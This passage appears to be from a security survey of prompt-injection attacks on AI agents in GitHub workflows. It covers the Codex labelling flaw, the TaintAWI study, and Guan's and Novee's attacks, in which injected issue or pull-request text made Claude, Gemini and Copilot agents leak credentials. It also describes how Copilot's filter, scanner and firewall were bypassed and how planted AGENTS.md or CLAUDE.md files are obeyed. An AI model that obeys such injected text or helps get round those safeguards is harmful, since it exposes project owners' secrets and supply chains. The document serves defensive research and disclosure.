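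The later stages are plausible in general, because an attacker had already done something similar to TanStack, a publisher of open-source JavaScript packages. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) quotes TanStack's explanation that a trusted cache caused its own pipeline to expose a publishing token as the token was created. Codex's npm package used the same kind of short-lived credential, which Cline also adopted after its unauthorised release.

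### What rests on Depi's word

Depi sells a platform that searches for attack paths in widely used software. Worty and Madder write that this platform flagged the Codex workflow, and that customers brought the finding to Depi because they thought it was a false alarm. Outsiders cannot check this story, which advertises Depi's product.

Outsiders can check the entry point because OpenAI's workflow file was public. It shows that a stranger's text went directly into the prompt of an agent that anyone could start. Wang and colleagues also described the flaw six months before Depi published. The evidence for the sandbox escape, the extracted tokens and the route to the release pipeline comes from Depi. Antipov uses public information to qualify these findings, but he does not report that anyone repeated the tests.

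OpenAI's reaction gives the account some support. Depi submitted its findings through Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed the workflow and later allowed Depi to publish. Antipov puts the initial reward at $1,000, with the final assessment still under way. We cannot tell from this modest first payment which stages OpenAI confirmed or whether it rejected any. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the official npm package, and Codex users did not have to install a fix.

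### The warning in May and the report in November

Wang and colleagues reported the labelling workflow to OpenAI before their study appeared in May 2026, and the study lists the company's response as "Acknowledged". It is unclear whether OpenAI had changed anything by then, because the study gives the same status to Google's example workflow, which it elsewhere says Google had updated.

Depi's researchers seem to have begun at about the time the study appeared. In their article of 11 November, Worty and Madder write that they had started working together six months earlier and made the Codex discovery in their first joint operation. They must therefore have told OpenAI between roughly May and early November, though Antipov does not give the date of the report. If they began their search after OpenAI's acknowledgement, the vulnerable workflow must have stayed in place for some time after the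 first warning. The dates are too imprecise to establish how long, or to rule out that the two groups found the flaw almost simultaneously.

The earlier warning explained how an attacker could reach the agent, but not how they could get from there to a release. Wang and colleagues identified the exposed prompt and the setting that admitted every user. They deliberately excluded cache poisoning and sandbox escapes from their study, and treated a sandbox as a limit on what the agent could do. Someone at OpenAI who read only their example would have learned that a stranger could steer the agent and affect labels, and could reasonably have judged this less urgent than a threat to the npm package.

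Acting on the warning would have stopped Depi's attack only if OpenAI had chosen the right recommendation. Restricting the agent to trusted users would have kept a stranger from starting it, but most issues would have gone unlabelled. Checking the agent's answer against a list of labels would not have stopped the attack. Wang and colleagues also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. That would help only if the restriction kept the agent from running anything else, since Daelman's test attacks on the Claude Code Action succeeded even when the agent fetched the issue itself.

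OpenAI eventually removed the agent. Antipov reports that the public workflow now calls a model through OpenAI's API without any tools for running commands. The text of an issue can therefore no longer cause commands to run on the runner, which closes the entry point that Depi used. A user can still try to persuade the model to mislabel an issue, such as by labelling a colour theme request as a bug.

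## A survey of 13,392 GitHub workflows that call a language model

OpenAI's labelling workflow was one of hundreds with similar flaws that Wang and colleagues found in public GitHub repositories. They wrote a program called TaintAWI and ran it on 13,392 workflow files from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 workflows, which they reviewed by hand, judging 496 to be exploitable.

The survey groups Prompt-to-Agent and Prompt-to-Script flaws under the name Agentic Workflow Injection (AWI). Despite the name, a workflow can have an AWI flaw without containing an agent. A step that asks a model for a summary is enough if a later step acts on that summary.

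### How the researchers chose the workflows

The researchers collected 1,027 actions from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's marketplace for reusable actions and found another eight by keyword search. Of these 1,035 actions, 1,033 had a usable description file, and a language model classified each of those from its documentation and code. It labelled 160 as agentic, because the model inside them can use tools or works in a loop, and 572 as plain model calls that return text. The other 301 did not use a language model. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 actions and agreed with 95.9% of the model's entries.

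The researchers then searched GitHub for workflow files that refer to these actions by name. The search seems to have included the 301 actions without a language model, so some of the 13,392 workflows may not call a language model.

The survey also missed workflows that start an agent from the command line, which are becoming more common. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of workflow files in about 196,000 active repositories. It found that ready-made actions accounted for 73.9% of new agentic workflows in the second quarter of 2025, but only 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. The survey also missed many workflows that do use ready-made actions. It contains 5,212 workflows that use the Claude Code Action, while Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* counts more than 12,000 public ones.

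### How TaintAWI follows a stranger's text

TaintAWI uses taint analysis, a long-established way to find injection flaws without running a program. It marks data from outsiders as tainted, follows that data through the program and raises an alert if it reaches a sensitive operation without passing an adequate check. To apply this to workflows, Wang and colleagues had to specify the sources of tainted data, the sinks where it can do harm and the guards that stop it.

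The sources are the parts of GitHub's event record that an outsider can fill in, such as the title and body of an issue or pull request, comments, reviews, branch names and commit messages. A placeholder that inserts the whole event record also counts as a source, since it includes these fields.

In a Prompt-to-Agent flaw, the sink is the prompt of an agentic action. In a Prompt-to-Script flaw, it is a later step that makes a change, such as editing an issue, pushing a commit or calling GitHub's API. Guards are conditions that keep an outsider from starting the model's step.

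TaintAWI splits each workflow file into its triggers, jobs and steps, and uses them to build a dependency graph. Its nodes are values and operations, such as an issue title, an environment variable, a prompt or a script. A control-flow edge connects an operation to one that may run after it. A data-flow edge shows that a value can pass between two nodes, including nodes in different jobs. TaintAWI also examines shell scripts and JavaScript inside the workflow file to find these edges.

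It then applies five rules. In these rules, τ(u) = ⊤ means node u is tainted, and u ⇝ v means data can flow from u to v.

| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source | An outsider controls u | τ(u) = ⊤ |
| 2. Propagation | τ(u) = ⊤ and u ⇝ v | τ(v) = ⊤ |
| 3. Prompt-to-Agent | τ(u) = ⊤, and u is a prompt of an agentic action | Report Prompt-to-Agent |
| 4. Model output | τ(u) = ⊤, u is a prompt of action A, and v is an output of A | τ(v) = ⊤ |
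| 5. Prompt-to-Script | τ(v) = ⊤, v is a model's output, v ⇝ w, and w is a sensitive later step | Report Prompt-to-Script |

One of GitHub's starter templates shows how the rules work together. The template has a model summarise each new issue in a single paragraph and posts the summary as a comment. The issue's title and body are tainted under rule 1, and the prompt that contains them is tainted under rule 2. Rule 3 does not apply because the template makes a plain model call without tools. The summary is tainted under rule 4, and it reaches the command that posts the comment, so TaintAWI reports a Prompt-to-Script flaw under rule 5.

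Rule 4 is the main addition to ordinary taint analysis. It treats anyone who influences a prompt as also influencing the answer. Ordinary analysis follows data as a program copies or transforms it, but a model can write a summary that shares no words with the issue and still reflects what the issue's author wanted. Without this rule, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 exploitable workflows and no Prompt-to-Script flaws. However, the rule ignores degrees of influence, so it treats a yes-or-no answer and a page of free text as equally tainted, although a stranger can do much less with a yes-or-no answer.

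### Why an instruction to the model does not count as a guard

A path from a source to a sink is harmless if no outsider can start the run, so TaintAWI also checks for guards. Some actions have a setting for who may start them, and a workflow's author can also write a condition into the file, such as requiring a maintainer to label the issue first. TaintAWI does not count a setting that admits everyone as a guard.

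Many of the vulnerable workflows relied on an instruction in the prompt to ignore injection attempts. Wang and colleagues do not count this as a guard, because the model reads the instruction alongside the attacker's text. A check for write access gives the same result whatever the issue contains, but the effect of an instruction depends on the model, its version and how persuasive the attacker is. Nobody can therefore tell from the workflow file whether the instruction will stop the next attack. Isbarov and colleagues also consider defences outside the model harder to bypass than those in a prompt.

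The guards that TaintAWI counts as effective control who can start a run, but not whose text the agent reads. If a maintainer asks an agent to look into a stranger's issue, the maintainer passes the check and the agent reads the stranger's text. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a case in which someone without write access influenced a run that a maintainer had authorised. Wiz also warns that settings that admit automated accounts can let an outsider start an agent indirectly. Some workflows that the survey counts as guarded may therefore still be open to attack.

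### From 881 tainted workflows to 343 new findings

The survey's main figures fit together as follows.

| Group | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | 13,392 |
| Outsider's text can reach a sink | 881 |
| An effective guard blocks the path | 362 |
| TaintAWI reports a flaw | 519 |
| False alarm on manual review | 23 |
| Exploitable on manual review | 496 |
| Already public but still unfixed | 153 |
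| Previously unknown | 343 |

Of the 881 workflows with a tainted path, 362 were guarded and 519 were reported. Manual review confirmed 496 of the reported workflows (95.6%) as exploitable. Of these, 103 have a Prompt-to-Agent flaw and 419 have a Prompt-to-Script flaw, with 26 counted in both groups.

Most of the effective guards were built-in settings of the action. In 306 workflows such a setting was the only effective guard, in 27 the only one was a condition that the workflow's author had written, and 29 workflows had both. Only 56 of the 881 authors had therefore added a working check of their own. Just 21 of the 1,033 actions offer any control over who can start them, but guards are fairly common mainly because those 21 include the Claude Code Action and the Codex Action, two of the most widely used.

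Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of agentic workflows triggered by issues or comments restrict who can start them, compared with 41.1% of the tainted workflows in the survey. Much of the difference probably arises because they analysed twelve named coding agents and left out general model utilities, which make up most of the survey's exploitable cases. They describe their figure as exploratory because it reflects what a workflow file declares, not whether the restriction works.

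Issue titles or bodies were an entry point for attackers in 429 of the 496 exploitable workflows, compared with 50 for pull requests and 24 for comments and reviews.

### Most of the exploitable workflows had no agent

The 496 exploitable workflows make up about 3.7% of the sample. Of these, 393 (79.2%) use the same action, GitHub's ai-inference. It only sends a prompt to a model and returns its text response, so the model cannot open files or run commands.

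The number of workflows with only a Prompt-to-Script flaw is also 393. This match is expected because rule 3 can never apply to an action without tools. The other 103 are the ones in which an outsider could steer an agent, as in the attacks on Gemini CLI and Cline. They make up about 0.8% of the sample, which is a better measure of how often the survey found this danger than the 3.7% figure.

The share of workflows that Wang and colleagues judged exploitable varies greatly by action. The table shows how many workflows in the sample use each action and how many of those they judged exploitable.

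| Action | What it runs | Built-in control over who starts it | Workflows in the sample | Exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference | Plain model call | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |
| Gemini CLI Action | Agent | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| Claude Code Base Action | Agent | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Codex Action | Agent | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Action | Agent | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

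The two actions with built-in controls have the lowest rates. Anthropic's Claude Code Base Action has none, and its rate is about 35 times that of the Claude Code Action. This suggests that safe defaults matter more than the choice of model or vendor.

The comparison is imperfect because people use the two actions for different jobs. TaintAWI may also miss some flaws in workflows that use the Claude Code Action. According to CodeAnt AI, that action can itself add current comments to the prompt, in which case the workflow file contains no placeholder for TaintAWI to follow.

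The high rate for ai-inference is partly due to projects copying a flawed template. Of TaintAWI's 519 reports, 93 concern copies of an old version of the GitHub template that summarises new issues. That version inserted the model's answer directly into a shell script, which made script injection possible. GitHub fixed this in late February 2026 by making the script read the answer from a variable, but a stranger can still influence the comment that the workflow posts. Projects that had already copied the template kept the old version until somebody edited it.

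Wang and colleagues also found more than 100 workflows based on Google's example for sorting issues or on something similar, but only 31 of the exploitable cases they found use Google's action. Guards in some of the copies may explain the difference.

The possible damage ranges from a silly comment to control of the runner. In 391 of the exploitable workflows, an outsider could affect something written to GitHub, such as a label, a comment or an edit. There are also 307 cases that involve running a shell or another tool. At least 204 of these have no agent, since only 103 workflows do. In the old GitHub template, the outsider might choose what the shell runs, but in other workflows the shell may run a fixed command, with the outsider influencing only a value it uses. The total of 307 does not separate these situations, so it overstates how often an outsider could run code.

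### What "exploitable" means here

The researchers classified a workflow as exploitable if they reviewed it and concluded that an attack was possible under their threat model. They did not attack the 496 workflows. In this threat model, the attacker is an outsider with an ordinary GitHub account who can open issues, submit pull requests and post comments, but cannot change the workflow file or the project's settings.

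An attack could therefore fail for reasons that the review did not test. The model might refuse, a secret might be missing, or the project might have a policy that the workflow file does not show. Some workflows may not have worked at all. To decide whom to notify first, Wang and colleagues selected previously unknown cases in repositories with at least one star (GitHub's form of bookmark) or one successful workflow run. Only 187 of the 343 met this condition, so the other 156 were probably in repositories that hardly anyone used.

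*We cannot simulate AI security research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is sceptical of such findings in general, arguing that the leading models are getting harder to deceive and that a deceived agent's workflow token is usually too limited for a serious attack on a project's users. Both points have some merit, but they apply best to agents. To exploit a Prompt-to-Script flaw, an outsider may only need the model to give a slightly wrong answer, and the model has no obvious reason to refuse. Cline's triage job had a limited token but was still unsafe, because it shared a cache with a job that published releases.

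Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) reports that outsiders have attempted injection attacks on public repositories that use agents from several vendors. Microsoft believes that one attacker was using a fork of a large documentation project to test which attempts worked.

Logs of past runs would help determine how often such attempts succeed. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of logs from GitHub Agentic Workflows, notes that a workflow's definition describes intended behaviour. However, most of the survey's workflows use a different product, and GitHub deletes older logs.

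### What the maintainers replied

Of the 187 cases the researchers prioritized, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reporting a flaw. The researchers asked the maintainers to open one and did not publish technical details. They formally reported the other 85 cases.

The researchers had received 26 replies by the time they wrote their paper. Maintainers had fixed 21 of the flaws and accepted three more as genuine. The other two replies were acknowledgements from OpenAI and Google. Two of the fixed flaws have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. One was in nnU-Net, a program for analysing medical images, and the other was in XTuner, a toolkit for training language models.

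Wang and colleagues write that the fixed and accepted cases affect 23 repositories with more than 130,000 stars in total. Of those stars, 75,373 belong to openai/codex, whose maintainers had only acknowledged the report. Without the OpenAI and Google repositories, the total is about 57,000. Ten of the 23 repositories have fewer than ten stars.

The replies are some evidence that the findings were sound, since 24 maintainers decided in the researchers' favor and no maintainer rejected a report in the listed replies. But a maintainer may change two lines of a workflow file as a precaution without checking whether an attack would succeed. Most maintainers had not replied, and they may have disagreed, abandoned the project or never seen the message.

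### The comparison with other detectors

Wang and colleagues ran four other tools on the same sample. Two of them, Prompt Injection Scanner and Aikido's search rules, look for outsiders' text in prompts. The other two, Argus and GitHub's CodeQL, are general analysers of workflow files, so the researchers gave them TaintAWI's list of agent prompts to watch. Each tool raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts but found only 66 to 78 of the 496 exploitable workflows.

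The comparison favours TaintAWI because the 496 workflows are TaintAWI's own findings. TaintAWI therefore scores 100%, and the total leaves out any flaw that only another tool found. The other tools also had no rule for following a model's output, which most of the 496 cases require. The researchers deliberately left this rule out because it was the main idea they were testing. On the 103 Prompt-to-Agent cases, the other tools do much better and find between 64% and 76%.

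To estimate what TaintAWI had missed, the researchers sampled 100 alerts from each of the other four tools on workflows that TaintAWI had not reported. Of these 400 alerts, 13 were genuine flaws. The four tools raised about 5,800 alerts outside the 496 cases. At the same rate, about 190 of those would be genuine, though several tools may have flagged the same workflow. The check is also weak evidence about missed Prompt-to-Script flaws, because none of the other tools found any of the known ones.

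Maintainers would still waste less time on false alarms with TaintAWI, because it produced the fewest alerts and nearly all of them were confirmed on review. It also analysed the whole sample in just over 12 minutes on one server, which is fast enough for routine use.

### Passing only the issue number

Wang and colleagues advise giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text itself. This keeps the text out of the workflow's scripts and the maintainer's instructions, but the model still reads the same untrusted text as the result of a tool call.

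The Google example that the researchers criticise already works in a similar way. An ordinary step runs a command to fetch the open issues and puts them into the prompt, but the workflow was still vulnerable. Restricting the agent's commands would help just as much if the text had been in the prompt from the start.

The security company Trail of Bits treats the recommended pattern as a risk. The attack routes listed in its *Agentic Actions Auditor*, a set of instructions for reviewing workflow files with Claude Code, include prompts that tell an agent to fetch an issue or pull request. Trail of Bits also notes that the fetch happens at run time, so it cannot be detected by analyzing the workflow file alone.

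The advice could therefore make a workflow look safer than it is. TaintAWI doesn't treat an issue number as a source, because an outsider can't write anything in it. If an author replaced the issue's text with its number, TaintAWI would probably report no tainted path, even though an outsider could still influence the agent.

### Other counts and newer tools

The closest thing to an independent check on the survey is *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month. It reports that 4,174 of 112,568 GitHub workflows could be hijacked, based on tests in private copies with synthetic secrets. This rate, 3.7%, matches the survey's only by coincidence. The paper's sample included ordinary workflows that do not use a model, so the rate among agentic workflows must be far higher than the survey's.

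Fendley and colleagues report one hijackable workflow for every 13 repositories. This is hard to reconcile with the count by Ogenrwot and colleagues, who found 9,265 current agentic workflows in about 196,000 repositories, or roughly one for every 21. Part of the gap may come from how each group chose its repositories, since Fendley and colleagues included only those that already had workflows. Until somebody explains the rest, neither 496 nor 4,174 is a sound basis for estimating the total on GitHub.

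Any such total would also go out of date quickly. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that a year after adopting agentic workflows, 44% of repositories no longer have any that the researchers' tool can detect. Some of the surveyed workflows have probably disappeared without anyone fixing the flaw.

Detection tools cover parts of the problem. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* warns authors who let anyone start an AI action, which would catch the setting that OpenAI used in its labeller. The instructions from Trail of Bits also cover scripts that execute a model's answer as code, one of the more dangerous forms of Prompt-to-Script, but they recognise only five actions by name and follow references to other workflow files only one level deep.

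In July 2026 GitHub announced prompt injection detection for its own analyser in *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026). GitHub lists the new query under JavaScript and TypeScript, where it looks for users' text in an application's system prompt. A project that relies on it would still need another tool, or a careful reader, to find an issue title in a workflow's prompt.

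## Vendors' review and coding agents that disclosed credentials

Most of the flaws in the survey came from how projects had built their own workflows. Vendors also offer ready-made agents that review code or fix bugs, which a project can add with little design work. On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three of these agents, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In each case, text written by an outsider caused the agent to disclose credentials belonging to the project that ran it.

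Guan called the attack Comment and Control, a play on "command and control", the security term for the channel an attacker uses to direct hijacked computers and collect stolen data. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. Guan began with Anthropic's agent, then tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Fendley, Liu and colleagues later used the same name for their count of hijackable workflows.

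### Three agents and what they gave away

| Agent | Outsider's text | What started the run | Credentials disclosed | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Opening the pull request | Anthropic API key and workflow token | A comment on the pull request, and the run's log |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title, body and comments of an issue | Opening the issue or commenting on it | Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue |
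| GitHub's Copilot agent | A hidden part of an issue's body | A person assigning the issue to Copilot | Workflow token, Copilot API token, personal access token and a single-use code for the job | A file in Copilot's pull request |

Claude Code Security Review is an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for security problems. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt and placed no limits on the agent's tools. The agent's process also inherited every environment variable on the runner, including the credentials. In Guan's test, the model followed instructions placed in the title and reported the credentials as a security finding, which the action then posted.

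As Guan acknowledges, a stranger could have done this only to projects that used the action and gave runs from forks access to secrets, for example by using `pull_request_target`.

No such condition applied to the Gemini CLI Action, which attackers could exploit through GitHub issues. The researchers opened an issue and then added more forceful comments. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the attack included a fake section of instructions. Four months earlier, in the PromptPwnd research, Daelman had extracted a Gemini key from a copy of Google's triage workflow.

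GitHub's Copilot agent writes code to address an issue and opens a pull request. It starts only after an authorized person assigns it the issue, which should guard against malicious requests from strangers. But GitHub's web page does not display text marked as a hidden comment, while the agent receives the issue's full text. The person who assigned the issue would have seen only a harmless request, and the agent would have acted on the hidden text as well.

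GitHub had also built three protections around the agent, and Guan got past all of them. A filter removed sensitive variables from the environment of the commands the agent ran, but the credentials were still accessible elsewhere on the runner. A scanner looked for credentials in the agent's changes before they left the runner, but it did not recognise them in an altered form. A firewall limited the network addresses the agent could reach, but it permitted uploads to GitHub.

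Guan describes his work as the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major vendors' agents. Daelman's research had already covered agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so whether Guan's was the first depends on what counts as one pattern. Guan's larger addition was the Copilot attack, which succeeded despite defences GitHub had designed to stop such attacks. He does not report that anyone used these attacks to steal from a real project.

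### Why the credentials came back through GitHub

Review agents have to post their reviews on GitHub, and coding agents have to upload their code there. If the repository is public, anyone can read the result. An attacker who can influence what an agent writes by sending it instructions through GitHub can therefore read stolen credentials there too, without needing a server to receive them.

Security teams often look for data theft by investigating a machine's connections to unfamiliar addresses. A GitHub Actions run normally contacts GitHub to download the project's code and report its results. In Guan's attacks, the credentials also went to GitHub, over a connection the agent needed for its job. A firewall that blocked that connection would have stopped the agent from working.

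A project would have to examine what the agent wrote to notice the theft. The scanner on Copilot's changes was meant to do this, but it could catch only what it recognised. Anthropic's agent also left the credentials in the log. Guan considers the log the stealthier route because maintainers seldom read it and an attacker can collect the credentials without leaving a trace in the pull request's discussion.

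The owner of a key posted in a comment has to revoke it even if the comment is deleted, because others may have copied the key. Public archives can also keep a record of deleted posts, which is how Bargury recovered the January issue in the Cline case.

Guan contrasts the attack with the more familiar kind of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a web page and waits for a user to ask a model to read it. Many workflows start as soon as a pull request or issue arrives, so the attacker chooses when they run. The Copilot case falls in between, because the attacker had to wait for a person to act but didn't need them to do anything unusual.

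His recommendation is to list what an agent may use and refuse everything else, for tools, secrets and network addresses alike.

### Novee's tests on the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security reached a similar result by a different method. Companies pay Novee to try to break into their systems, which is called penetration testing, and Meged builds AI agents for that work. Novee (2026) announced his findings on 28 July, ahead of a talk on 5 August at Black Hat USA, a security conference. He tested the repositories where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their coding agents. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes from the talk, he chose the vendors so that nobody could blame the flaws on a customer who did not understand the technology.

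Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) counts three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex.

The Claude Code findings concerned the Claude Code Action as Anthropic had configured it for its own repository. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a pull request whose description contained a tidy bug report. The agent took commands from the report, the harness approved them and the workflow posted their output in the discussion. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, says the text arrived in an issue instead. Meged could run code on the runner, read any file there and take both the API key and a GitHub token. Microsoft also found that the Claude Code Action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted text.

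Several times, Anthropic fixed a flaw Meged had reported, and he then found another way in. He told Help Net Security that in the final round he recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing to the repository or leaving anything in a log. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a later Claude Code flaw in which requests to an attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, carried the stolen data. Meged was probably referring to this method. The flaw may also be the one listed as CVE-2026-54316, which Mynavi News describes as harder to exploit because the attacker also had to misuse an outside service.

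Google's repository used the security settings that Google recommends for workflows that process untrusted text. According to Help Net Security, the operator had configured a restriction, but the harness did not enforce it at execution. Mynavi News reports that an attacker could have stolen a GitHub token held by the agent's parent process and used it to compromise the main Gemini CLI repository. Changes to the repository could then have reached organisations that run Gemini CLI.

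Google disclosed this flaw in GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, the April advisory that also covered Pillar Security's work. Press accounts tend to apply the advisory's severity score of 10.0 to the attack through an issue. But Novee's announcement applies it to an exploit that needs no model, in which Gemini CLI automatically trusted files and settings supplied at startup, before its sandbox was running. The score is therefore a poor measure of how easily a stranger could steer the Gemini model with an issue.

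In OpenAI's repository, the vulnerable workflow ran Codex in more than one stage to find duplicate issues, and the stages shared a working folder. At the start of a run, Codex loads `AGENTS.md`, which holds a project's standing instructions for agents. An issue could cause the agent in one stage to change that file, and the next stage would load the altered version as the project's instructions. Codex's sandbox protects certain files from changes, but Mynavi News attributes the flaw to a mistake in the condition that marks files as read-only.

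The Codex attack gave a stranger lasting influence over later stages, but Mynavi News does not list stolen credentials among its effects. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, writes more broadly that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' repositories, a description that best fits the Claude Code case. SC Media reports that more than 100 public repositories had similar configurations, but this does not establish that attacks on them would succeed.

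### The harness as the security boundary

Meged argues that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism in these attacks, and that the vulnerabilities were in the harness. When no person checks each step, only the harness can stop a model's request before it is executed. Its decisions about commands, files and output can each be reasonable but together leak a secret.

Suppose a harness lets an agent run any command that only reads files, since reading changes nothing on the runner, and the workflow posts the agent's report on the pull request. If the agent reads a file that contains a key and includes the key in its report, the workflow publishes it. The approval covers only whether the command could damage the runner, but the publishing step relies on it without any check that the output is fit for strangers to read.

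The same reasoning applies to a list of approved websites. An operator may approve a site because its owner is trustworthy, even though anyone can upload to it. In the Codex workflow, one stage was allowed to write to its own folder because that seemed harmless, and the next stage trusted the folder because it belonged to the project.

Meged recommends checking data again where it is used instead of relying on a label from an earlier stage. A publishing step would then treat the agent's report as untrusted, even if the harness had approved every command the agent ran to produce it. He also advises teams to trace each output or file that an agent can influence to whatever later uses it with different privileges.

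The evidence supports much of this. Gemini CLI would have been open to the startup exploit even if its model had refused every malicious instruction. Anthropic's repeated patches also suggest that the problem went beyond one badly written check. But calling prompt injection a mere delivery mechanism understates the model's part in the Claude Code attacks, which could begin only if the model followed instructions in a stranger's text. Such attacks would fail more often with a more resistant model, even in the same harness.

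A second check also has limits. Guan got a credential past GitHub's scanner, which checked at the point of use. If the credential is kept out of the agent's reach, no scanner has to recognise it afterwards. A workflow's author can also set boundaries outside the harness, as OpenAI did with the read-only token in its labelling workflow.

### Fixes, bounties and warnings

| Finding | Vendor's response | Public vulnerability record |
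|---|---|---|
| Guan: Claude Code Security Review | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation | None |
| Guan: Gemini CLI Action | Accepted the report and paid a bounty | None |
| Guan: Copilot agent | Closed the report, then reopened it and paid a bounty | None |
| Novee: Claude Code | Issued several patches | CVE-2026-54316 |
| Novee: Gemini CLI | Changed which inputs it trusts when nobody is present to approve them | GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g |
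| Novee: Codex | Separated the workflow's stages and documented `AGENTS.md` as untrusted input | None reported |

Anthropic first rated Guan's finding 9.3 out of 10, then raised the rating to 9.4 and paid him $100. It told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". This implies that projects should not run the action on strangers' pull requests. Guan objects that blocking one command achieves little, because the agent can get the same information in other ways.

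Google paid $1,337. GitHub at first closed the Copilot report, saying that it could not reproduce the result and that the problem was a known issue without significant security risk. Guan replied with evidence from the agent's code that GitHub had meant to keep these credentials away from the agent's commands. GitHub then reopened the report and paid $500. It called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and told Guan it was exploring further restrictions. According to Techzine, GitHub had published plans in March for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for Actions.

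What GitHub calls an architectural limitation can still be a vulnerability. A quick fix was unlikely because the filter protected one process while neighbouring processes kept the credentials they needed. But that is no reason for users to accept the risk, which most of them could not have known about when they assigned an issue to Copilot.

Meged speaks well of Anthropic's conduct. He told Help Net Security that its pipeline runs dozens of checks, that each patch closed the specific hole and that Anthropic paid a bounty every round. But he complains that paying for one bypass at a time treats each finding as isolated and closed, when he learned from each patch where the boundary had moved and where to look next. He prefers Google's description of its change as an update to the trust model because it identifies the underlying problem.

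Mynavi News reports that the vendors had fixed all the issues Novee found before publication. Underhill warns that other organisations with multi-stage Codex workflows may still be exposed. OpenAI could separate the stages in its own repository but could not edit other organisations' workflow files.

### Whether such flaws need public advisories

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* criticises the three companies for paying Guan without publishing an advisory or requesting a CVE entry. (Microsoft owns GitHub.) The article argues that this left people on older versions unaware of the danger.

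An advisory matters because projects may keep using a vulnerable version of an action. A maintainer may pin a workflow to one version so that the code cannot change without review, and the workflow will then not receive later patches automatically. Software that warns about vulnerable components generally relies on published records, such as advisories. A new warning in the documentation helps someone setting up the action for the first time, but someone who installed it a year ago has little reason to read the documentation again. Owners may also have to check for past attacks. Guan advises Copilot users to check whether issues they assigned in the past contained hidden text, which they would do only if they had heard about the flaw.

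The vendors' replies to Guan suggest a reason for not publishing advisories. An advisory usually names the affected versions and a version that fixes them. Anthropic had blocked one command, so advising users to upgrade would have overstated the new version's safety. GitHub operates the Copilot agent itself, so customers have no patch to install. If a vendor regards susceptibility to prompt injection as a permanent property of its product, it will never have a complete fix to announce.

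This is a stronger reason to avoid a misleading advisory than to publish none. A vendor can warn owners about a dangerous configuration and tell them to change it, even if no version is safe. Anthropic's silence is harder to defend because it rated the flaw 9.4, which is in the critical range. Given Guan's condition about forks, the flaw threatened only projects that exposed secrets to outsiders' pull requests, and a short notice could have shown maintainers how to check whether theirs did.

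Google published its Gemini CLI advisory nine days after Guan's post, and Anthropic eventually obtained a CVE entry for one of Novee's findings, so both companies were willing to publish records about their agents. They may have distinguished between a defect in the harness, such as a restriction that it fails to enforce, and a model that follows instructions in a stranger's text. Meged's findings make that distinction hard to apply, because a leak can result from several parts that each work as intended.

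Advisories matter even more when a product no longer receives fixes. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Google had deprecated Gemini CLI instead of fixing a newly disclosed flaw in how the program installs plugins. Existing copies will stay exposed.

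## The GitInject experiments: configuration files in a pull request

Meged's attack on OpenAI's workflow worked because one stage of the run could rewrite `AGENTS.md`, Codex's file of standing instructions. If a workflow reviews pull requests, an outsider may be able to change this file without tricking an agent, by including a new version in the pull request. In this attack, called configuration-file injection, the harness loads a file from an outsider's pull request as the owner's instructions.

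Isbarov and colleagues tested the attack with GitInject, an open-source program that runs attacks against real GitHub workflows. They published their results in June 2026 and revised them in November. Seven of the nine models they tested followed the instructions in the planted files. Four of those seven refused the same requests when they appeared in the pull request's description.

### How an outsider's file becomes the owner's instruction

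A project's owners can use a configuration file to tell an agent which test command to run or which naming rules to follow. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, Codex reads `AGENTS.md` and Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. These files contain ordinary text, and the agent is supposed to obey them.

An attacker adds one of these files to a fork, or edits the existing one, and opens a pull request that also contains a normal-looking change. The pull request starts the project's review workflow. A checkout step copies the merge commit into the workspace, the folder on the runner where the agent will work, which puts the attacker's file where the owner's file would be.

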